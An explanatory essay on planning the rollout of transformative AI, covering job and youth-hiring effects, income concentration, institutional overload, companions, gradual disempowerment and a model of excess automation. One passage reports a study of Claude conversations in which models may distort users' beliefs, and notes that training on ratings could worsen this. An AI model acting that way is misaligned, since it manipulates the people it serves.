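# Planning the deployment of transformative AI and the social costs of an unplanned rollout

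## What it means to plan the deployment of transformative AI

Planning the deployment of transformative AI means deciding jointly, and in advance, how fast and in what order an economy and its institutions will adopt the technology, and what they need to prepare first. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that the world needs such a plan. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes his central complaint: "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." Gates had wanted innovation to go faster all his life, but he wrote that with AI, people need time to prepare.

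AI systems can now do a good deal of skilled work unaided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts that length at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour.

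AI use has spread more widely than deeply. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports that 24.6% of businesses in the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. Other counts are much higher because they measure different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists 55.9% for US businesses that paid for an AI product through the payments firm Ramp, and nearly nine in ten for the organisations in a McKinsey survey. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

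### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Consultants and governments use the word "transformative" far more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) tries to define it more precisely by grading change on its breadth (how many areas of life change) and extremity (how much they change). The lowest grade covers AI that permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. The middle grade covers AI that changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only the top grade, "radically transformative" AI, matches the industrial revolution.

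But a planner cannot ignore the lower grades. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing AI, with no further technical advance, could transform a single domain, and gave mass surveillance as an example. They also left open whether milder changes would come first and serve as a warning, so a planner who waits for warning signs before preparing may not get any.

Deployment means putting AI to use in the economy and in institutions, as distinct from building it. AI companies often use the word to mean only the release of a model, but here it also includes what hospitals, banks and ministries do with the model afterwards. Two countries could end up with the same systems in the same places but have deployed them at a different pace or in a different order. Pace is the speed at which AI goes from first use to full use, and order is which sectors, users and uses receive a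 capability first.

In an unplanned rollout, the pace and order of deployment result from separate decisions that nobody coordinates. Each firm may plan carefully, with a budget, a timetable and a good AI strategy, while nobody looks at their combined effect. In extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), Gates described how that effect can get out of control: one company automates and cuts its prices, its competitors come under pressure to follow, and where established firms hold back, start-ups move in.

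The alternative is coordinated planning, which means deciding jointly and in advance how fast and in what order to deploy AI, and how to prepare for it. This does not require the state to own the models or the data centres. Airlines follow common international rules regardless of who owns them, and Gates cites aviation rules as one of his models for governing AI. Joint decisions can be put into effect through laws, technical standards and agreements between companies.

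A plan might include a pause in AI development, but it doesn't have to. Fried (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* that in early December 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. If nobody prepares anything during a pause, society will be no readier when it ends. A plan can also speed things up. That same week, Gates's *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposed seven steps for lawmakers' first 100 days, including faster use of AI in public services and safety checks on new models. He would probably support a credible proposal for a worldwide slowdown, but "I don't think that's going to happen", he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*.

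Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, that he agreed with Gates about the problems but disagreed with some of his solutions. Etzioni argued that existing US agencies can do the job if they enact the right policies, and that a country that slows down alone may be overtaken. These are serious objections to new agencies and to unilateral slowing, but weaker objections to planning itself, since a dozen existing agencies would still have to agree on what they were preparing for.

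### Building, releasing and adopting

A planner can act at three stages: building, release and adoption. A developer builds a model by training it, and a planner can cap or pause that training. The developer then releases the model by opening it to customers or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Publishing the weights lets anyone run and alter the model. Workplaces and institutions then adopt the model by fitting it into their work.

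US policy in 2026 has concentrated on release. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out making this a licence requirement. Gates told GeekWire, a technology news site, that he could not see what threshold the testers were looking for or what would happen when a model crossed it. His criticism is fair, because testing gives officials information but they have no plan without a rule for what to do about a bad result.

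Gates's own letter leans towards adoption. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists his seven steps, which include pilots in public services, tax rules that favour employment and standards for the AI companions that children use. Another step would require developers to share safety evaluations before release and give regulators powers to act. None of the seven limits training, although Gates also endorses restrictions that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed.

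Slowing one of the three does not necessarily slow the others. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the roughly three quarters of US businesses that do not yet use AI, by the Census Bureau's count, could still adopt the models already on sale. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week could start using it all day. Any job losses from adoption could therefore keep growing for years without new models.

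The three points affect one another. Revenue from adoption helps pay for training, and a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most control over who adopts it. But the example shows why a planner has to match the measure to the harm. A pause on training does little for a clerk whose employer is about to install a model that was trained last year. Criminals can misuse a model as soon as they get hold of it, so rules for offices do little to stop them.

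### When a disruption counts as avoidable

Disruption alone does not prove that anyone should have planned. Avoidable disruption is harm from deployment that a feasible plan would have prevented at a cost smaller than the harm. Write H₀ for the harm under an unplanned rollout, H₁ for the harm under the plan, and C for the cost of the plan, including any benefits that arrive later because of it. The harm prevented, H₀ − H₁, counts as avoidable disruption if

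H₀ − H₁ > C.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an unplanned rollout would cost displaced workers $10 billion in lost earnings. Phasing the technology in over several years would reduce that loss by $4 billion but delay benefits worth $5 billion, so this plan fails the test. Starting retraining a year ahead would cost $1 billion and reduce the loss by $3 billion, so it passes, and that $3 billion counts as avoidable. Workers would still lose the other $7 billion, but neither plan offers a worthwhile way to prevent that.

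The plan used as the standard of comparison must be feasible. If Gates is right that a global slowdown will not happen, nobody can use one as that standard, however much harm it would prevent in theory. The comparison must also account for leakage. Etzioni asked what a tax on American AI use would achieve if customers switched to Chinese models. In that case, the plan would prevent less harm than its designers expected and would cost more. The plan must also be one that people could have drawn up with what they knew at the time.

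The sum also doesn't show who bears the losses. A billion dollars in delayed benefits, spread over every consumer, counts the same as a billion dollars in lost wages in a few towns. Gates observes that the people who most need time to adjust are those with the least. A planner who agrees will give these people's losses extra weight and should say so, because the extra weight can reverse the result.

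Because the test is a comparison, the size of a disruption doesn't show whether a less harmful alternative existed. Neither does a period with little disruption, which is what most employers have reported so far. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

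These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence about what comes next, because the firms were using AI so lightly and the same executives expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the following three years. Total headcount can also hide changes within a firm, such as hiring fewer beginners and keeping more experienced staff. Gates concedes that the effect on jobs is still small, but *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes him as saying that if Congress waits until the effect is much larger, "it will be too late". This argument is persuasive for measures that take years to build, such as a retraining system, but much less so for a benefit payment that a government could raise within weeks.

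### Harm that ends and harm that lasts

Unlike lasting harm, transitional harm ends once people and institutions have adjusted. In an abridged reprint of his essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates contrasts the effect of AI with the Great Depression. US unemployment stood at roughly 25% in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the next decade, but it fell as demand and investment returned. The effect of AI, he writes, "will not go away with an economic cycle", because AI can replace human thinking itself and most of the new jobs will require skills that take years to learn. This is a forecast, and Gates himself expects cheaper software to create new demand for some engineers.

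A planner who wants a stricter standard of "lasting" can borrow one from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced. By that standard, a recession is transitional, but a surveillance state that has made opposition impossible may be lasting.

Delay by itself reduces transitional harm, since older workers retire and younger ones train for something else, but it only postpones lasting harm unless someone uses the time to change the outcome. Harm that is transitional for a society can also be lasting for a person. An economy may recover from a wave of layoffs in ten years, but a construction worker who was 55 when it began will not get those years back. Gates cites research linking factory closures in parts of the United States to deaths from opioid overdoses, which no later recovery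 reverses.

### Adapting to AI that works as intended

Much of the work on AI safety addresses the danger that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend, or that people will use a working system to do harm. Even if researchers solved both problems, a worker who earns $20 an hour could still lose a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour, to use Gates's example. The robot works properly, its owner means no harm, and customers may even pay less, but the worker loses income immediately and may wait years for a share of the gain.

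AI adaptation means preparing society for the effects of transformative AI, so as to reduce or avoid harm. The term comes from climate policy, where adaptation means living with the warming that emission cuts will not prevent. Adaptation is much harder when change is fast, as the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued about earlier upheavals. If machines take over most tasks across fifty years, many people can finish their careers in their old jobs, but hardly anyone can if it takes three years.

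People disagree about who will need adaptation most. One worry is that poor countries, which build little of the technology and have little say over it, will feel the disruption long before they see the gains. But Gates told GeekWire that job losses would hit rich countries first, and that in the poorest countries AI would do more good than harm by making up for a shortage of doctors, teachers and farm advisers. Each view could be right about different countries, depending on whether a country mainly lacks skilled workers or mainly sells their services abroad.

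### The planner's tasks

Someone who has to draw up a deployment plan, or judge one, faces these tasks in roughly this order:

1. Sort the harms. Externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides, need particular attention, because firms have little reason to take them into account.
2. Test whether firms, left to themselves, would adopt AI too fast. One yardstick is adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers that retraining and job placement can return to work in a year.
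3. Set the pace, with the price of delay on one side and the price of speed on the other.
4. Decide how much to plan at all, and how much to leave to firms and to later correction.
5. Choose the order of deployment. Defenders may need a capability during the adaptation buffer, the time between its first appearance in a few hands and its wide availability.
6. Prepare incomes and institutions for more than one future. Gates's ideas of taxing AI and reserving some work for people belong here. So does societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.
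7. Assign authority. Gates wants new national and international bodies; Etzioni would use the agencies that exist. Either way, somebody must have the power to act on a trigger, a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that starts or stops a measure in the plan.

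## Sorting the social harms a plan could prevent

AI could harm society in many ways that a deployment plan would do nothing to prevent, so it helps to sort the harms by what would reduce them. Some shrink only if many firms or governments act together, because a firm or government that holds back alone loses customers or influence to the rest. Coordinated planning is most useful for these harms. Others need one legislature to pass a law, one company to redesign a product, or people to have enough time to adjust.

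### Lost jobs and blocked careers

AI can destroy jobs by doing the work, but it can also create them by making products cheaper so that people buy more. Economists at the French Treasury consider the net effect still uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). Beginners face a further problem because much of their work follows written rules and is easy to check, and language models do that kind of work well. An employer who wants fewer juniors can stop advertising for them instead of dismissing anyone.

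The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from the US. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

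Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would now employ 1.10 times as many young people as in November 2022. They employ 0.89 times as many, so the shortfall is

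1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

A year earlier it was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the 19% fall, so total employment in the age group dropped by only about 2%. That is still a poor result, since employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11%.

Employers opened the gap by hiring less. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, and departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Using data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to the model, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly asked it for help.

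Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the AI diagnosis is flawed. As MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) summarises their case, job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in spring 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, when the US central bank was raising interest rates. Technology, finance and consulting firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Roughly 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in these sectors, compared with under 2% in the least exposed.

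Interest rates alone probably don't explain the gap. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves that gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, with a standard error of almost 6, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. A weak market for graduates could account for much of the gap. But universities mostly teach written-down knowledge, which models reproduce well, so adjusting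 for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

The French evidence is similar to the American evidence. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations had also fallen. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

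In Canada the slump in youth hiring looks more general. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame, as MoneySense reported in November 2026 in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' account of the same study, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Yet economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations than in others, with no matching difference in how often workers lost or left their jobs. Their comparison starts in 2019, before ChatGPT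 was released, so ChatGPT can't explain all of the difference.

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, partly because the economists measured different things. In the American data, the two most exposed groups included about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11% fall among those workers cuts employment in the age group by about 6%. The age group is less than a tenth of all workers, so the loss is less than 0.6% of total headcount, which a study of firms' total employment could easily miss. The French result on headcount is therefore compatible with a real effect on beginners.

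The studies also make different comparisons. Statistics Canada found that the slump reached unexposed jobs too, which counts against AI as the main cause but doesn't exclude a smaller, additional effect on exposed jobs. According to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*, Swedish researchers attributed the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but they also found that, within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

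Differences between the samples explain some of the rest. ADP's records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and the fixed set leaves out young people who joined a new company. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that national surveys show smaller gaps. They trace the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration.

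The American and French comparisons can show that young people fell behind in exposed occupations, but not why. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't gives better evidence of the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) did this with the résumés of 62 million US workers, treating a firm as an adopter once it advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, however, MindLounge reports that Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to government registers and found that firms using chatbots did not account for the fall in early-career jobs there. Firms also choose whether to adopt, and one that recruits AI specialists may already have decided to hire fewer juniors.

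Almost all these researchers agree that employers are hiring fewer young people but not dismissing more of them, and this is the most useful finding for a planner. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in unemployment to weak hiring. Longer notice periods or higher severance pay would do little for people who were never hired.

The harm looks transitional for most of those affected, though the transition is slow. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less, and the loss took around ten years to fade. If AI has permanently removed the tasks on which beginners learn, recovery could take longer, because an economic upturn would not bring those tasks back.

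Coordination could help keep firms training beginners. A firm pays to train a beginner, and a competitor can then hire that worker away. The routine work beginners did used to cover part of the cost. Without it, each firm has reason to leave the training to others, and all of them may run short of experienced staff a decade later. A levy on every employer in an occupation, paid out to those who take on trainees, would address this. It would help whether AI or interest rates caused the hiring slump, but if hiring was about to recover anyway, much of the money would go to firms for people they would have hired without it.

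### Concentrated income and wealth

When software replaces an employee, competition may pass the saved wage to customers as lower prices. Otherwise the money goes to the firm's owners, the AI supplier or the remaining staff. Genre and Parpais report that French firms in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026 expected productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their own prices. If the firms are right, customers will see little of the gain. But the firms may be wrong, since a competitor with the same software can undercut them.

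There is little direct evidence that AI has already concentrated income. The share of US business output that goes to workers fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947, but most of that decline came before generative AI. Earlier automation gives more reason for concern. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) estimated that 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 came from falling relative wages among workers who lost routine tasks to machines.

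AI can narrow the gap in output between new and experienced workers in the same job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised their output by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. This is good for new agents who have a job, but it doesn't show how many agents the company will want next year.

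This harm is more likely to last than a hiring slump, because wealth earns a return and its owners can use it to influence the tax laws that would otherwise reduce it. Slower adoption would delay the problem without changing who owns the machines. The remedy is mostly law, especially taxation and competition policy, and each country can write its own. Governments need to coordinate only to the extent that companies can move themselves or their profits abroad to escape a tax.

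### Institutions overloaded by machine-made submissions

Many institutions have relied on effort to keep their workload down. A grant application or a legal complaint used to take days to write, so few people wrote one without a reasonable chance of success. Let p be the chance of success, R the reward and c the cost of preparing a submission. A person who cares only about the money will submit if

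p × R > c.

If a submission has a one in a hundred chance of earning a $500 reward, it is worth $5 to the sender, who won't spend a day on it but might well spend two minutes with a chatbot. Somebody still has to read it, and because the sender doesn't pay for that reader's time, the resulting overload is an externality in the strict sense.

The curl project documented an example of this. Volunteers maintain curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and from 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-made junk. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours apiece. A worthless report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work, and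 the project was receiving about two reports a week.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026), Stenberg reported that the share of reports describing a real flaw had dropped from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. Stenberg also blamed careless human reporters, so AI doesn't account for the whole decline. By spring 2026, he said that much of the junk had gone but that the team was receiving a flood of reports that were often good. Better models may therefore improve the submissions an institution receives and still leave it with too many to read.

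Public bodies have had similar trouble. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with the help of AI.

The flood of submissions looks temporary, since institutions can cap submissions, charge for them or use AI to read them. But effort may permanently stop being a sign of quality. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com. A carefully tailored letter used to indicate a good worker, but stopped doing so once anyone could generate one. They estimate that without this signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

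Much of this harm can be handled without a coordinated plan, since curl and the National Institutes of Health each acted alone with a simple rule change. Courts and benefit offices have a harder problem because people have a right to file with them, and a cap on filings would shut out some people with good claims. They need more staff or new procedures, which take time to arrange. Advance warning from developers about what a new model will make easy would take little effort and could prevent months of backlog, so it would probably pass the test for avoidable disruption.

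### Weakened trust and shared knowledge

People who get an answer privately from a chatbot have less reason to ask in public, where others could read the reply. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured this effect in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT. The individual programmer gets a quick answer, but the people who would have found the public one later lose out, including developers who train models on such sites.

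A second route is persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiment is good evidence of how much a model can persuade a willing participant in one sitting, but weaker evidence about elections, where voters hear from many other sources and most will not debate a chatbot.

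Some of this harm will pass as people learn what to distrust, much as they learned to ignore email scams. A public archive is harder to rebuild once its contributors have left, and people who have learned to distrust everything may dismiss real evidence along with the fakes.

Coordination would help with one part of the problem, which is showing where images came from. A technical mark of an image's origin is of little use unless camera makers, AI developers and social networks all support it, and none of them gains much by going first. Coordination would do far less for Stack Overflow, because no feasible plan would have kept programmers from using a faster tool. Governments could still pay for public reference works that the market no longer supports.

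### Personal relationships and children

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. They are always available and rarely disagree, and a company that earns more from longer conversations has little reason to encourage users to log off. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the American nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had tried a companion and about half used one regularly. A third had discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person.

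How much harm chatbot use does is unclear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. A four-week study of adults also can't show how years of use affect a child.

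Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships. Users rated the riskier conversations higher than the rest, so a company that trains its models to earn high ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse.

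Adults can drop a habit, so for many users the harm may be transitional. A teenager who misses years of practice at friendship can't repeat those years and may feel the effects for much longer. Some families have lost children to suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and their loss is permanent whatever a court decides about the cause.

Better products and ordinary law can prevent most of this harm. In late 2025 the companion company Character.AI gave itself less than a month to end open-ended chats for users under 18, which suggests that companies can make this change quickly under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. But teenagers can move to a less careful competitor, so the same rule has to apply to every company. A national legislature can impose that rule without planning how fast AI is deployed across the economy. As with other age limits, it must also find a way to check ages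 without collecting everyone's identity documents.

### Loss of human influence over the economy and the state

In the last kind of harm, people gradually lose control of the institutions that run their lives, though no machine rebels and nobody stages a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps, and each of them is open to objection:

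1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Critics can reply that this is too generous to the present, since many people live under governments that already ignore them and have less influence to lose.
2. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. A government needs taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. History offers awkward cases, however. Slave owners needed slaves and gave them nothing, while Norway's government draws a large income from oil and still answers to its voters. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, though, so it shows that good institutions can survive such an income, which is a weaker point than showing that they would grow up under one.
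3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of this influence. The obvious objection is ownership: a shareholder doesn't need to work in a company to control it, and people could instruct AI systems to act for them. That helps those who own shares, and only as long as they can follow what the systems are doing.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. But AI can also make regulators better at catching it. The outcome depends on who gets the better systems and has more reason to use them.
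5. Failure in one area spreads to others, as when a company uses its profits to shape the laws that govern it. The same connections can also correct failures, since voters can break up a monopoly and courts can restrain a government. These corrections work best while the voters and courts still matter to those they restrain.
6. The drift could end with people unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently. This is the most contestable step. A gradual decline leaves many chances to notice and reverse it, and people who still have votes can use them. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is competition, because a state or company that insists on slower human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

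Little evidence bears on the argument as a whole. Payroll data show that employers still depend overwhelmingly on human work, and executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, which is too little to suggest that they have handed it control of their companies. The third step looks plausible if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, but the sixth is much more speculative. If the argument is right, though, this harm would last longer than any of the others, because the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer be able to.

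Coordination matters more here than for any other harm. A single ministry can use the law to keep people in charge of its decisions, but a company or country that gives up speed alone in a competitive field puts itself at a disadvantage. The test for avoidable disruption is inconclusive because nobody can put a credible number on the harm, but it does support measures that keep options open and impose little burden. Governments could track how many decisions in courts, ministries and armies still involve a person with the power to refuse, and could agree in advance on the decisions they will not delegate. A general slowdown would be far more burdensome, and this argument is not yet strong enough to justify one.

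### The harms compared

| Harm | Best current evidence | Likely duration | What a plan could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Total employment at ADP's firms rose by 6% from November 2022 to June 2026 | Transitional for society, sometimes lasting for the person | Prepare retraining and income support early |
| Blocked entry to careers | A 19% shortfall in the US; similar hiring patterns in France; a broader slump in Canada; cause unsettled | About ten years after a normal recession, longer if training tasks have gone | Share the cost of training beginners among employers |
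| Concentrated income and wealth | Strong for earlier automation, weak so far for AI | Lasting without new law | Little through pace; tax and competition law do most, with some coordination between states |
| Overloaded institutions | At curl, real flaws fell from over 15% of reports to under 5% | Flood transitional; loss of effort as a signal may last | Warn institutions early and fund those that cannot turn people away |
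| Weakened trust and shared knowledge | Stack Overflow activity fell by about 25% in six months; experiments on persuasion | Mixed | Get companies to adopt common marks of origin; fund public knowledge |
| Harm to relationships and children | Wide use among US teenagers; uncertain evidence of harm | Often transitional for adults, possibly lasting for children | Little; product changes and national law can do most of it |
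| Loss of human influence | Mostly argument, with little direct evidence | Lasting if it happens | Agree which decisions stay with people, and track how many do |

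## Testing whether firms would adopt AI too fast

Firms that adopt AI without coordinating will not necessarily adopt it too fast. If a company had to bear every cost of replacing a hundred clerks, including the costs to other people, it would replace them only when the gain was larger than the harm, and a planner could not improve on its decision. Economists therefore look for an externality. Firms adopt too fast when they escape part of the cost, and too slowly when they miss out on part of the benefit. If both happen, whether adoption is too fast or too slow depends on which is larger.

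Layoffs alone don't show that firms are adopting AI too fast, because the wage a clerk loses is money the employer saves. That transfer may be unfair, and a government can compensate the clerk for it, but it doesn't make adoption inefficient. The case for slowing firms down requires a further loss that they cause but don't bear.

### Lost demand

Workers are also customers, so when one firm lays off workers, other businesses lose some sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect with N identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm chooses x, the share of its tasks to automate.

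Each automated task saves the firm s, the difference between the wage and the price of AI. It also costs the firms as a group l in lost sales, because the displaced worker has less to spend. Automation gets harder as a firm moves on from its easiest tasks, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the work rises. If X is the average share automated across all firms, each firm's profit per task changes by

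s·x − l·X − k·x²/2.

One firm makes up only 1/N of the average. When it automates one more task, it keeps the whole saving s but loses only l/N in sales, and its rivals bear the rest. It stops when the next task no longer pays, which is where s − l/N − k·x = 0. So each firm chooses

x = (s − l/N) / k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss l and choose

x = (s − l) / k.

The gap between the two is

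l(1 − 1/N) / k.

These formulas hold as long as both shares lie between zero and one.

Suppose there are five firms, the wage is 1 per task and k is also 1. AI does a task for 0.30, so s = 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 0.70 on these firms' goods, so l = 0.35. Each firm automates 0.70 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%. Workers' total income falls to about 56% of its original level, compared with 76% at the joint optimum. Each firm also gains less from automation, about 0.022 per task instead of 0.061. These numbers are hypothetical and don't describe any real industry.

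A firm's best choice is to automate 63% even if it foresees the whole slump, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does. Competition increases the excess automation. A single firm would automate 35% because it would bear the whole loss, while firms in a very crowded market would each automate 70%, twice the joint optimum. If the model is right, the problem should be worst in industries with many small competitors and less severe among dominant technology companies.

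### Taxes, basic income and agreements between firms

A tax on each automated task can close the gap if it equals the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, l(1 − 1/N), which is 0.28 per task in the example. The firm then weighs a saving of 0.70 against the tax and its own lost sales of 0.07, and automates 35% of its tasks.

The tax doesn't have to be exact. The lost profit grows with the square of the gap, so a tax of only 0.14 would remove three quarters of that loss. Measuring automation would be harder, because a tax office would have to work out from payroll and purchasing records how many tasks a firm had automated. A company could also present its layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting.

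A universal basic income does not close the gap, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have lost a job. Suppose it adds $10 million to spending in the example. Each firm sells $2 million more whether it automates or not, so automating another task saves it the same amount as before. The payment protects people's living standards, but it could widen the gap slightly if higher sales attract more competitors. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. It takes the same percentage of whatever the firm earns, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable.

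Wage insurance works better because it goes only to people who have lost work. If it raised the share of income they recover from 30% to 65%, l would halve and so would the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are therefore criticising only one kind of income support. If AI becomes so cheap that automating every task is the joint optimum, they expect the tax to have nothing left to correct and a basic income funded from profits to replace it as the main remedy.

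An agreement among the firms to limit automation would be hard to sustain. If all five promised to stop at 35%, each would earn more by breaking the promise, and its rivals would find it hard to see how much work it had automated. An agreement among only some of the firms would limit automation less. Three firms acting together would take account of three fifths of the lost sales and automate 49%, while the other two would still automate 63%.

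### Testing the assumptions

Wages are fixed in the basic model, but layoffs would probably push them down and make workers cheaper to keep. If the wage fell to 0.60, firms would automate about 26% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 9%. This gap is smaller than the one in the basic model, but it closes completely only if the wage drops to about 0.32, barely above the price of the AI, which would be terrible for workers.

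The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. That is too strict, but even if owners spent half of their profits on the five firms' goods, each firm would still automate about 58% of its tasks, down from 63%.

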